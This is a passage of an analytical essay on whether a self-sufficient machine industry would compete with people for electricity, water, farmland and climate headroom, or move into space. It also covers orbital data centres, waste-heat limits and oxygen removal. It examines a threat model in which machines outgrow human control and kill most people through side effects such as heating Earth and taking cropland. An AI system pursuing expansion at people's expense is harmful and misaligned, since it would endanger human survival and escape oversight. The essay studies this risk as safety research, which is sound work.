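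Data centres can also raise other people's electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to data centres, including expected growth in their demand. Divided equally among the region's roughly 67 million people, that would be about $140 each.

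Richards and colleagues would point out that these are contests between groups of people, since companies own the data centres. But electricity prices respond to demand regardless of who creates it. Machines that earned their own money could outbid people for electricity without being hostile to them, and households that could not pay would lose power.

### Competition for water and land

Data centres' water use is harder to measure, partly because power stations use water too. A United Nations University institute said that data centres could consume 9.3 trillion litres a year by 2030 (reported in Canakci, 2026, *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*). That is more than the roughly 6 trillion litres people drink each year, but only about 0.2 per cent of the fresh water they withdraw for all purposes, mostly for farming.

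ETV Bharat's *World’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacentre Starts Operations In China* (2026) compares the same projection with the domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. That works out to just under 20 litres per person a day, enough for only basic needs.

Much of the 9.3 trillion litres would probably not be used to cool servers. The IEA has projected that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, so 9.3 trillion litres is nearly 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating about 1.5 litres is enough to remove the heat from a kilowatt-hour. Most of the rest would presumably be used to generate the electricity, and how much that takes depends heavily on the type of power station.

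This competition led to a dispute in the desert city of Tucson, Arizona. The developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data-centre complex called Project Blue on 290 acres (about 1.2 square kilometres) outside the city. City officials expected it to use about 2.4 billion litres of water a year, roughly 2 per cent of what the city's utility supplied. The developer offered to pay for a pipeline so that the site could eventually use treated waste water. Many residents still objected to the project's demand for water and power, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the annexation that would have given the site city water.

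Beale then proposed a cooling system that would use very little water. Such systems generally need more electricity, so the developer could partly replace one scarce input with another. The residents had influence because the original design depended on the city's consent, which a machine industry that already controlled its own wells and power stations would not need.

Cooling with seawater is another way to save fresh water. An undersea data centre off Shanghai, powered by offshore wind and cooled by the sea, began full commercial operation in May 2026. The developers say it uses no fresh water, over 90 per cent less land and 22.8 per cent less electricity, according to *China's "World's First" Underwater Data Centre Begins Operations*. But at its full capacity of 24 megawatts, it would use only about 1/2,300 of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. It also exchanges heat with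 the sea through copper pipes, so it still competes for the metal in Bardi's example.

Data centres have not yet made land scarce. If solar farms yielding an average of 10 watts per square metre had supplied all 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025, they would have covered about 5,500 square kilometres. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, nearly 9,000 times as much.

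A much larger AI industry could outbid farmers for land. Solar panels on the 0.6 hectares of farmland that support an average person would produce about 60 kilowatts, 600 times the power of a human body. American solar developers already commonly offer landowners several times the rent that a farmer would pay. If the industry grew that much, farmland would stay in crops only where planning rules protected it or where desert was cheaper for panels.

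### Whether these overlaps would last

While running, hardware tolerates almost all the conditions that people do. Air that suits people usually suits servers, and where it does not, the building can correct it. Hardware also works in many places that would kill a person, so the human range lies largely inside the machine range. In Hutchinson's terms this is the nested case, in which the population with the narrower niche has nowhere else to go. This counts against the idea that machines would avoid places where people live, and against Ellen's claim that human and machine needs barely overlap. Machines could still tolerate changes to the planet that people could not.

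The inputs overlap too, although people and machines use them in different forms. Electricity is the closest match, since homes and data centres often draw on the same grid. Water and land are easier to divide. Data centres use little compared with total human use, and most present conflicts are local, so current data centres don't threaten human survival. But these conflicts show that hardware can compete with people for the resources needed to grow food and heat homes, even though it needs neither food nor air.

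Machines that designed their own hardware could probably stop using natural fresh water. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so a chip factory that needed 20 million litres a day could produce it with about 3 megawatts, or some 3 per cent of the power the factory might already use. Machines might still take water from the nearest river because it was easier. They would still need energy whatever they were made of, and more efficient designs would not necessarily reduce that need, because machines could use the savings to do more computing.

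Future hardware could tolerate much more heat. NASA researchers have run simple silicon carbide circuits at 500 °C for more than a year. Those circuits had at most a few hundred transistors, whereas a leading AI chip has over 100 billion. But if machines could make complex chips from this material, their electronics could work on a planet hot enough to melt lead. They would then have one less reason to stop heating the planet before Earth became unliveable.

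Depending on living hardware would instead bring machines' needs closer to ours. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer containing human brain cells, which it has to keep warm and supply with nutrients and oxygen. Machines that depended on such cells could meet these needs with sealed tanks and would not necessarily need a living planet. Nothing in present engineering suggests that living cells will replace silicon for most computing.

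## Whether machine industry would move off Earth

Today's hardware works in most of the places where people live, so the separation thesis requires machines to have a reason to go elsewhere. Svedic and Bardi both suggest that space offers one. Their hope depends on three claims: that space suits machines better than Earth does, that machines would move there before they had transformed Earth, and that all of them would go. Even if the first claim is true, people would still be in danger if the other two were false.

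### Computers in orbit at the end of 2026

Several companies want to run AI in orbit, but they have launched very little computing hardware so far. The American start-up Starcloud launched a single Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite on 1 October 2026, the first orbital test for its Project Suncatcher research programme. It carries four of Google's own AI chips, which together have about the computing power of one server.

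The plans are far larger. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. SpaceX's first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million of them would use 120 gigawatts, about twice what all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists another proposal from the rocket company Blue Origin for 51,600 satellites.

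A licence does not guarantee that SpaceX will build the satellites. The company must put the first one into service by 2033 and finish by 2040, or lose its authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, wants Starship, the company's new rocket, to launch 30 times a day by 2030. *The heart of Starmind* compares this with SpaceX's record of 165 orbital flights in all of 2025. Amazon, which has its own satellite network, doubts that SpaceX can deploy the full million. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The objections included the risk of collisions.

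Smaller companies also depend on someone else's rockets. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, thinks its hardest task will be booking launches after SpaceX retires its current Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

Nvidia and SpaceX designed a computer rack for Starmind, but factories on Earth make the chips, solar panels and rockets for all these projects. The projects would run computers in orbit and leave the mines, refineries and chip plants on Earth. Even if they succeeded completely, they would not show that a self-sufficient machine industry could exist in space.

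### How much more sunlight there is

At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Bardi compares this with an average of 200 watts at the best sites on the ground, where night, weather and the seasons all reduce the total. By these figures, a square metre in orbit receives about seven times as much sunlight. He puts the "effective" ratio at ten to fifteen, but does not explain how he reached it.

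How much more sunlight a panel gets in orbit depends on the site it is compared with. A flat square metre of the Atacama Desert averages about 300 watts of sunlight over the year, so orbit offers about 4.5 times as much. If losses from dust, heat and wiring take another fifth of a desert solar farm's output, the ratio rises to nearly six. In Britain, where a square metre averages about 110 watts, the ratio is about 12. Bardi's higher figures therefore fit a cloudy country better than the deserts where he expects machines to put their panels on Earth. Google's claim of "up to eight times" is reasonable for an average site.

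Near-constant sunlight also requires an orbit that follows the line between day and night. In most other orbits, a satellite a few hundred kilometres up spends about a third of its time in Earth's shadow, which cuts its advantage over the Atacama to a factor of about three. SpaceX applied to use orbits that follow this line as well as orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, which pass through the shadow, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

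Solar panels produce more energy in orbit, but the advantage is limited. If one panel in orbit produces as much energy as seven on the ground, launching it makes sense only if the launch takes fewer resources than building six more panels and the batteries to cover the night.

### Getting rid of the heat

SpaceX promises "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling" in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing that answers its critics. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and the radiator area it needs follows from a standard law of physics:

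A = P / (2 × σ × T⁴)

Here A is the area of a flat radiator that sheds heat from both sides, P is the heat in watts, T is the radiator's temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 degrees, or 27 °C, each square metre sheds about 919 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator.

That figure assumes a perfect radiating surface with nothing warming it. If the surface radiates 90 per cent as well, and one side faces the Sun and absorbs 15 per cent of the light, each square metre sheds a net total of about 620 watts and the data centre needs 1.6 square kilometres of radiator. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun. Either way, the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels, which would cover nearly 3 square kilometres if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity.

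The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so hotter radiators can be much smaller. Raising the temperature from 27 to 77 °C nearly doubles the heat shed per square metre. This relationship is also a problem for the migration to colder regions that Ćirković and Bradbury proposed. Halving a computer's absolute temperature at best halves the energy it needs for each bit, but each square metre of radiator then sheds only a sixteenth as much heat. The computer would need at least eight times the radiator area to do the same work in the same time.

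Practical designs fall well short of the ideal. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a radiator of about 2 by 3 metres that weighs 5 kilograms and keeps the electronics at about 80 °C. It sheds 2 kilowatts of heat, less than a fifth of what a perfect radiator could shed at that temperature. Enough of them to shed a gigawatt would still cover only 3 square kilometres and weigh 2,500 tonnes. SpaceX's more ambitious design would give each satellite 110 square metres of two-sided radiators, edge-on to the Sun, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A perfect radiator of that size would shed 120 kilowatts at about 40 °C, so the design leaves some room for imperfections before the chips overheat.

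Moving heat from the chip to the radiator is a separate problem. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes heat as the hidden bottleneck, because chips have small hot spots, temperatures swing as a satellite passes in and out of sunlight, and radiators compete for position with panels and antennas. *Space-CIM* (2026) simulated ordinary AI chips, whose memory sits beside the processor, and found that they had to slow down when radiator capacity was limited. Chips that calculate inside the memory were less affected. Heat already limits the chips on Google's satellite, which can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off.

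None of this limits how much computing could take place in space. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading chips thinly across the solar panels, with solar cells on one side and a radiator on the other. A flat panel that faced the Sun, absorbed all the light and radiated from both sides would settle at about 58 °C. Running chips on the panel's electricity would not change this temperature, because the chips would turn that electricity into heat and the total heat would stay the same. Machines with enough of these panels to power their chips would therefore also have enough cooling, although chips so far apart would take longer to exchange data.

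### Launch, radiation and repair

Launch prices are the largest obstacle at present. Google estimates that orbital computing could become practical around 2035 if launches cost about $200 per kilogram, compared with $1,500 to $2,900 now, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* An environmental group quoted in KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) says an orbital data centre weighs 4 tonnes. If that is right for SpaceX's 120-kilowatt design, launching one today would cost $6 million to $12 million, or at least $50,000 per kilowatt. Even at $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost about $6,700 per kilowatt, about twice the $3,000 it costs to power a kilowatt of computing on the ground for five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The operator would, however, save on land and buildings.

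For machines that built their own rockets, energy would matter more than price. Aaron Boley, an astronomer at the University of British Columbia, told KALW that putting each ton in orbit takes 10 to 30 tons of fuel. If that fuel is methane plus the oxygen to burn it, launching a kilogram takes roughly 30 to 90 kilowatt-hours. A 4-tonne satellite that produced 120 kilowatts would generate that much energy for its own launch in six weeks to four months. Gravity is therefore a small obstacle for machines that can make and reuse rockets easily, which makes Bardi's migration more believable than it seems from today's launch prices.

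Radiation seems manageable close to Earth, although it can corrupt a calculation by flipping a bit in a chip's memory. Google exposed its chips to a dose equal to five years in orbit, and restarting them usually fixed the errors. In the tether design, other computers redo any work lost to an interruption. But low orbits lie inside Earth's magnetic field, which deflects much of the radiation, and five years is short compared with the journeys of several centuries that Svedic imagined. Machines further out would need heavier shielding, more spare parts or frequent replacement.

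Sending a technician to a broken satellite would also be expensive, so the simplest policy, as with Microsoft's undersea cylinder, is to leave failed servers alone and eventually replace the whole set. If Starmind's satellites lasted five years each, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million working. At 4 tonnes each, that is 800,000 tonnes a year, or about 22 launches a day if Starship carried 100 tonnes at a time. Satellites in low orbit usually burn up in the atmosphere after use, so their copper and gold would be lost.

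### Where the materials would come from

Machines in orbit could avoid this dependence on Earth only by getting materials elsewhere. Bardi points out that the Moon's surface has plenty of silicon and aluminium, the main ingredients of solar panels, and that some regions are rich in rare earth elements. Asteroids contain iron and nickel. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that escaping Earth's does.

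Chips are harder because they need small amounts of many elements, including copper, tantalum, gallium and germanium. Geological activity on Earth has concentrated these elements into ores. Bardi expects copper to be rare everywhere in space, though machines with abundant energy could extract it from ordinary rock. Nobody has tried this beyond Earth, and the largest asteroid sample a mission has brought back weighs about 120 grams. A chip factory on the Moon would also have to recycle nearly all its water.

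Space therefore looks better than Earth for collecting energy and workable for running computers, but manufacturing computers there is unproven. A machine industry could have good reasons to put most of its computers in orbit and keep its mines and chip factories on Earth.

### Why machines would probably use Earth first

Any industry in space would have to start from factories, power stations and launch sites on Earth. The asteroid belt contains far more metal than people have ever mined, but mining companies still dig in Australia because the ore there takes less effort to reach. Advanced machines would be better than people at rocketry, but also at mining. Their skill would make space their first choice only if it reduced the effort of working there much more than the effort of working on Earth.

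Machines that expanded into space would not have to leave Earth, either. As *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves* (from *If Anyone Builds It*) point out, they could use both Earth and space.

Orbit is also attractive now partly because people oppose data centres on the ground, as they did Project Blue in Tucson. SpaceX advertises the "infinite real estate" of space as an escape from this backlash. If people could no longer stop machines from building on Earth, the machines would lose this reason to leave.

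### How a quick move could spare Earth

Growing on Earth first matters less if that stage is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines on Earth use 1 trillion watts and double their use every two years. The human economy now uses about 20 trillion. If all further growth moves to space after six years, the machines on Earth stay at 8 trillion watts, less than half of what people use now. If the move comes after 20 years, they use about 1,000 trillion, or 50 times what people use now.

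The move could be quick if machines needed to launch only a small amount of equipment. Suppose they landed 100 tonnes on the Moon that could build copies of itself from local rock, and the total doubled every year. After a little over 15 years, the total would reach 4 million tonnes, as much as the whole of Starmind, with very little taken from Earth. By then Earth might be what Bardi calls a marginal energy resource, and the machines might have no reason to expand there.

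Nobody knows how to build such a seed, and chips would be the hardest part for it to make. Chips are also light, so it might be easiest to keep making them on Earth and build everything else from lunar materials. But then each doubling of computing in space would require another doubling of chip production on Earth, until the machines could make chips elsewhere.

Optimists sometimes compare Earth's resources to a penny on the pavement that a rich person does not bother to pick up. The comparison is fair only if the machines have left Earth and would have to make a special trip back, because enlarging a factory they still had here might take very little effort.

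Growth in space could also become dangerous later. SpaceX's application describes Starmind as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. The power of a million satellites would have to double more than 50 times to match the Sun's output, but a machine industry that kept doubling would eventually form the kind of Dyson swarm that could darken Earth.

### Whether all the machines would leave

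A reader of one of Ellen's essays on substrate-needs convergence objected that machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen answered that a population does not decide as a single planner does. He compared the objection to saying that an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island. Leaving Earth would take a lot of equipment and energy, so he expected selection to favour groups of machines that stayed and used those resources to reproduce. Even if some left for good, he thought the rest could end human civilisation within a few more decades.

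Ellen is probably wrong that selection would work against leaving. The first machines to reach an empty asteroid belt would have no competitors there, and their descendants could eventually far outnumber the machines on Earth. But his argument does not depend on that claim. When a plant spreads to a new island, it usually survives on the old one too. Selection could similarly favour migration among machines in space while favouring those on Earth that stay, and people would have to live with the machines that stayed.

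The reader then asked why parents can toilet train a child if nobody could persuade a superintelligent civilisation to stay off Earth. Ellen replied that children depend on their parents and have evolved to learn from them, whereas self-sufficient machines would not depend on people. A child who refuses also makes only a local mess. These are good reasons to expect machines to be harder to train, but as the reader pointed out, alignment research aims to design into machines what evolution gave children.

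The reader's other example was the cow in India. Cows could provide meat, but most Hindus have refused to eat them for many centuries. If people can show such restraint towards a less intelligent species, perhaps machines could have a culture that protected Earth. Ellen objected that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short compared with human evolution. He added that cows and people need similar surroundings, that people benefit from the milk, and that some Indians do slaughter or export cattle. Another reader pointed out that a family with too little land to graze a cow can benefit economically by letting it wander and feed on other people's land.

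The cow is a good counterexample to the idea that any useful resource will soon be used to the full, but it is weaker evidence that restraint can last without benefiting those who practise it. Antarctica is perhaps a closer comparison, because rival governments have agreed to leave it alone. They signed a ban on mining there in 1991, and it has held so far. But mining under kilometres of ice would be extremely expensive, so governments have not yet had much reason to break the ban. Machines would have more reason to use Earth, because it has rich ores and existing factories.

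Ellen's most demanding claim is that restraint would have to be nearly universal, because a single group of machines that broke the rule could keep growing. This is true only if nobody stops that group. A group that returned to Earth with 1 million watts of machinery and doubled it every year would need about 24 years to match the power use of the present human economy. A thousand such groups arriving together would need about 14 years. The other machines would have that long to find and shut down the violators, so the rule could survive many violations as long as enforcement was faster than growth.

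Enforcement would still be a large task. The machines in space would have to agree on what counted as a violation, watch the whole planet, including the seabed and underground, and keep enough force nearby to act. They would have to do this without building so much equipment on Earth that enforcement caused the harm it was meant to prevent. They would also have to keep this goal for as long as people were to survive, even as their own software and hardware changed.

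That last requirement is the hardest for the separation thesis to meet. Machines that had lost interest in Earth would have no reason to protect it from others. They might do so if they valued people, or if they feared a rival would grow strong there. But they could also deal with a rival by occupying Earth themselves.

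## What large-scale machine industry on Earth would do to heat, land and air

The equations for one-way harm showed that machines that stayed on Earth could kill people through side effects alone, but the numbers in them were invented. Real numbers exist for part of the damage, because scientists know roughly how much heat Earth can radiate, how much sunlight reaches its land and how much oxygen its air contains.

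### How much waste heat is too much

Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. People use about 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts (TW). Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so this waste heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre. The warming it causes follows from a simple formula:

ΔT = λ × P / A

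ΔT is the eventual rise in Earth's average temperature, P is the extra heat in watts and A is the area of Earth's surface. λ is the warming in degrees for each extra watt per square metre. A typical estimate for λ is 0.8, which corresponds to about 3 °C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles. At that value, present waste heat warms the planet by 0.03 °C. Greenhouse gases have about a hundred times the effect. *Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2022) puts the extra heat they had trapped by 2021 at 4.1 watts per square metre.

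Warming Earth by 10 °C would take 12.5 watts per square metre, or about 6,400 TW in total. That is 320 times the power people use now, or only 8.3 doublings.

The 6,400 TW could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Hansen and colleagues think doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.5 to 5.5 °C. At 5.5 °C, λ would be about 1.3 and 3,800 TW would be enough. If warming had no knock-on effects, such as melting ice and extra water vapour, λ would be about 0.3 and the figure would be 17,000 TW. Still, the whole range is only 7.6 to 9.7 doublings of energy use.

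The heat would spread unevenly. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page on the climate scientist M. G. Flanner's 2009 modelling, puts human-made heat at 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, about 10 and 17 times today's global average. People living near the machines would therefore notice the heat long before people on other continents did.

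### What 10 °C would do to people

Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air, so scientists combine heat and humidity in the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a healthy person sitting in the shade with plenty of water would probably die within about six hours. The practical limit is lower, since young volunteers in a hot, humid chamber at Pennsylvania State University began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C.

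A few places around the Persian Gulf and in the Indus valley have briefly come close to a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Climate scientists have calculated that some regions would start to reach it at about 7 °C of global warming, and that the areas where most people now live would reach it at 11 or 12 °C. Warming of 10 °C is therefore a reasonable marker for mass death, from failed harvests as well as heat.

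Extreme warming would not necessarily mean human extinction. About 50 million years ago, Earth was at least 10 °C warmer than it was before industry, and mammals, including early primates, did well. Air cools by about 6.5 °C for each kilometre of height, so people could still live in high mountains. They could also live in much of Siberia and on the coast of Antarctica.

Much more heat would make even those places uninhabitable. Climate models disagree about the threshold, but several suggest that an extra 12,000 to 24,000 TW, or 10 to 20 per cent of what Earth now absorbs from the Sun, would put so much water vapour into the air that temperatures would climb until nobody could live outdoors anywhere.

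### How soon growth could get there

The time that 8.3 doublings take depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Growth in energy use | Time to double | Time from 20 to 6,400 TW | Range for 3,800 to 17,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 580 years | 530–680 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 290 years | 265–340 years |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 195 years | 180–230 years |
| 15% a year | 5 years | 41 years | 38–48 years |
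| 100% a year | 1 year | 8.3 years | 7.6–9.7 years |

Published estimates for human energy use are similar. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, calculated that growth of 2 per cent a year would warm Earth by 3 °C in about 280 years and by 10 °C in about 350. His figure for 10 °C is 60 years later than the one in the table because he used only the basic law of radiation and left out knock-on effects, which he says would probably lower the energy needed to cause that warming.

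The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew tenfold every century, or 2.3 per cent a year, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years (UC San Diego, *outer limits diminishing resources*). At that rate, energy use would pass 6,400 TW after about 255 years. An updated calculation in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts a "doomsday" from direct heating up to several hundred years later than a 1975 estimate did, with human power use becoming a noticeable part of the planet's energy budget around 2250.

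AI could shorten these times, but by how much depends on which energy use is growing. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) notes that AI's demand for power has recently grown by 15 per cent a year. It calculates that if energy use kept growing at that rate, Earth would reach 100 °C in 67 years, compared with 333 years at 3 per cent. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that people would have less than 67 years, because Earth would become uninhabitable well before water boiled. On the paper's assumptions, warming would reach 10 °C after about 38 years.

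However, the 67 years come from applying AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses, from the first year. By the paper's own figure, AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from that amount adds about 40 years. The result also implies a starting temperature of about −18 °C, which Earth would have if its air trapped no heat. Using the true average of 15 °C takes off about five years, so the corrected answer is roughly a century. Data centres would take about 74 years to reach the 10 °C mark if their consumption kept growing by 17 per cent a year from its 2025 level.

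Growth rarely continues at such rates for that long. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that slow it, including the price of electricity. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, notes that the world economy grew by almost 6 per cent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent three doublings later, so the fastest growth in history may already be over. But he also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a new kind of economy could double every 7 to 16 days. If energy use kept pace, the 8.3 doublings would take two to four and a half months.

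The temperature could not rise that fast. Even if the top 70 metres of the ocean absorbed all 6,400 TW, they would take about five years to warm by 10 °C. This delay would give people some time, but it would also hide the danger, because a fast-growing industry could pass a lethal level of power use while the weather was still tolerable.

Industrial growth on Earth has to stop eventually. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that humanity's energy supply doubled in 30 years, and that at this pace it would take about 400 years to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. But a limit on growth protects people only if it stops the machines before conditions become unlivable for people. Liquid-cooled chips already run with cooling water at 45 °C, so a planet 10 °C warmer would cause only minor problems for machines.

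Machines that cared about people could offset the warming with a sunshade. Blocking about 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would cancel the heat from 6,400 TW, and most plants could tolerate the slightly dimmer light. But the shade would have to cover several million square kilometres and would need maintenance for as long as the industry ran.

### Why the source of the energy matters

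Nuclear power releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all its heat adds to what Earth receives from the Sun. Solar power beamed down from space also adds heat, because that sunlight would have missed Earth. Chaisson calculates that beaming down enough to raise the solar energy Earth absorbs by 4 per cent would warm the planet by 3 °C.

Unlike reactors, solar panels on the ground mainly take heat that sunlight would have produced there anyway and move it to wherever machines use the electricity. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls carbon-free energy a "temporary palliative" because further growth would still heat the atmosphere. That holds for reactors, but for panels it depends on how much light they absorb compared with the ground they cover.

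Solar panels in deserts absorb considerably more sunlight than the ground they cover. Suppose a square metre of pale sand receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight and reflects 35 per cent, while a panel reflects 10 per cent. The panel then keeps about 62 watts that the sand would have reflected, and it generates about 40 watts of electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore adds about 1.6 watts of heat, compared with about 3 watts for a nuclear plant. Covering all the world's deserts with panels might warm the planet by about 2 °C. Panels over dark forest would barely change how much sunlight is reflected.

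Bardi thinks machines would run on sunlight because supplies of fossil fuels and uranium are limited. Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory supports him on those fuels. At 6,400 TW, all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about three years, while deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that could fuel nuclear fusion, would last nearly 80 million years. So reaching the heat limit would probably take fusion, much better fission reactors or power from space, and no commercial fusion plant exists yet. Machines that relied on solar panels would reach a different limit first.

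### Panels or food

That limit is land. The table below shows how much electricity solar panels could provide, first with the gaps that today's solar farms leave between panels (about 10 watts per square metre of land) and then with the ground completely covered. Some pasture is also desert, so some land is counted in more than one row of the table.

| Land | Area (million km²) | Power at today's spacing | Power with full cover |
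|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara | 9 | 90 TW | 400 TW |
| All deserts except polar ones | 25 | 250 TW | 1,000 TW |
| Farmland, including pasture | 48 | 480 TW | 1,450 TW |
| All ice-free land | 130 | 1,300 TW | 3,800 TW |

The Sahara alone could supply several times the energy that people use today, which supports Bardi's view that machines would go to the deserts first. But covering all ice-free land with solar panels would provide less than 6,400 TW. An industry that ran on ground-based panels would therefore take all the farmland before its waste heat became deadly, unless it also covered the sea. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, where AI's energy demand grows by 15 per cent a year, panels cover the land by about 2100. They call collecting solar power in space the obvious next step, though Smith works for Blue Origin, which has plans for computers in orbit.

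The blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008), a reply to earlier work by Chaisson, assumed that an economy could use at most 10 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, leaving the rest for food, wild nature and unavoidable losses. That allowed about eight more doublings, which would take 560 years at 1 per cent growth or 180 at 3 per cent. But 10 per cent is about 12,000 TW, three times what today's panels could collect from all ice-free land. With those panels, growth would reach its limit almost two doublings sooner, and no ice-free land would be left for food.

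People could lose most of the world's farmland before there was physically too little food. Of the 48 million square kilometres of farmland, about 16 million are cropland and the rest is pasture. A hectare of grain at today's average yield provides enough calories for about 15 people, so eight billion people could in principle live on about 5.5 million square kilometres, a little over a tenth of present farmland, if they ate almost nothing but grain and shared it equally.

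People would not share the remaining food equally. Famines usually begin when the poor can no longer afford food, so hundreds of millions of people could starve while the world still grew enough for everyone. Clearing forests for solar panels would also reduce rainfall far inland, and crop yields would fall sharply if farmers could not get fertiliser. Even so, a million people would need less than 700 square kilometres of good grain land, so taking nearly all farmland could kill most of humanity without killing everyone.

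Sparing that land would be a real loss for solar-powered machines. The 5.5 million square kilometres are about 4 per cent of the ice-free land, and all cropland is about 12 per cent. Even 4 per cent is roughly a hundred million times the share of sunlight that a Dyson swarm would lose by leaving a moving gap for Earth.

### Whether machines would remove the oxygen

Heat and lost farmland would be side effects of machine industry, but machines might deliberately remove oxygen from the air to limit corrosion, which costs people roughly 3 per cent of the world's economic output. Because machines don't breathe, they would lose little without oxygen except the ability to burn fuel.

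Removing all the oxygen from Earth's air would be difficult because there is so much of it, about 1.2 million billion tonnes. Separating oxygen from air takes around 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so extracting all of it would use as much energy as people now use in about 2,000 years. The machines would then have to store it. As a liquid, it would cover the planet 2 metres deep and boil back into the air unless they kept it at about −183 °C. They could instead bind it to iron as rust, but that would take more than a million times the iron that people smelt in a year. They would need to bring metallic iron from asteroids or Earth's core, because nearly all iron ore is already oxidised and smelting it releases the oxygen, either as a gas or in carbon dioxide.

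Removing a little of the oxygen in the atmosphere would not harm people much. Removing a quarter of it would leave the air at sea level with about as much oxygen as the air in a town at 2,400 metres has now, and the highest permanent settlements are more than twice that high.

Sealing the equipment in nitrogen takes far less energy than removing oxygen from the atmosphere. Producing enough nitrogen to fill a container like Microsoft's undersea one takes about 30 kilowatt-hours. The energy required to remove half the atmosphere's oxygen would produce enough nitrogen for about 6 million billion of these containers, and less than 1 per cent of them would fit on Earth's surface.

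Drying the air looks even less practical, because evaporation from the sea replaces the atmosphere's moisture in little more than a week. Machines would have to cover or remove the oceans. Their waste heat would also make the air harder to dry, since air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, and nearly twice as much after 10 °C of warming.

Selection among machines does not make these projects more likely. A group that spent centuries' worth of energy on altering the atmosphere would share the benefit with every rival, but it could keep the whole benefit of using better paint on its own machines. If substrate-needs convergence changes the air, it is much more likely to do so through by-products than through an effort to prevent rust.

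Oxygen could also fall slightly by accident. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory would use up about 4 per cent of the oxygen in the air, which is equivalent to moving 350 metres uphill. The carbon dioxide released would be far more dangerous and could warm the planet by 10 °C or more. If every plant died, people would starve long before they suffocated, because the oxygen already in the air would last for many thousands of years.

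### By-products that machines can ignore

If machines cooled themselves by evaporation, they would strain fresh water supplies early. At about 300 TW they would evaporate as much fresh water as people withdraw for all purposes, and at about 3,200 TW as much as all the world's rivers carry. Seawater or dry cooling would avoid this, though river water might still be easier to use far from a coast.

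The most dangerous by-products may be gases that are harmless to breathe. Chip factories use carbon tetrafluoride to etch wafers, and aluminium smelters also emit it. The gas is almost inert, but it traps heat thousands of times as effectively as carbon dioxide and stays in the air for about 50,000 years. Roughly 2 billion tonnes of it, about the world's annual steel output, would warm Earth as much as 6,400 TW of waste heat. This estimate is somewhat low, because each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before.

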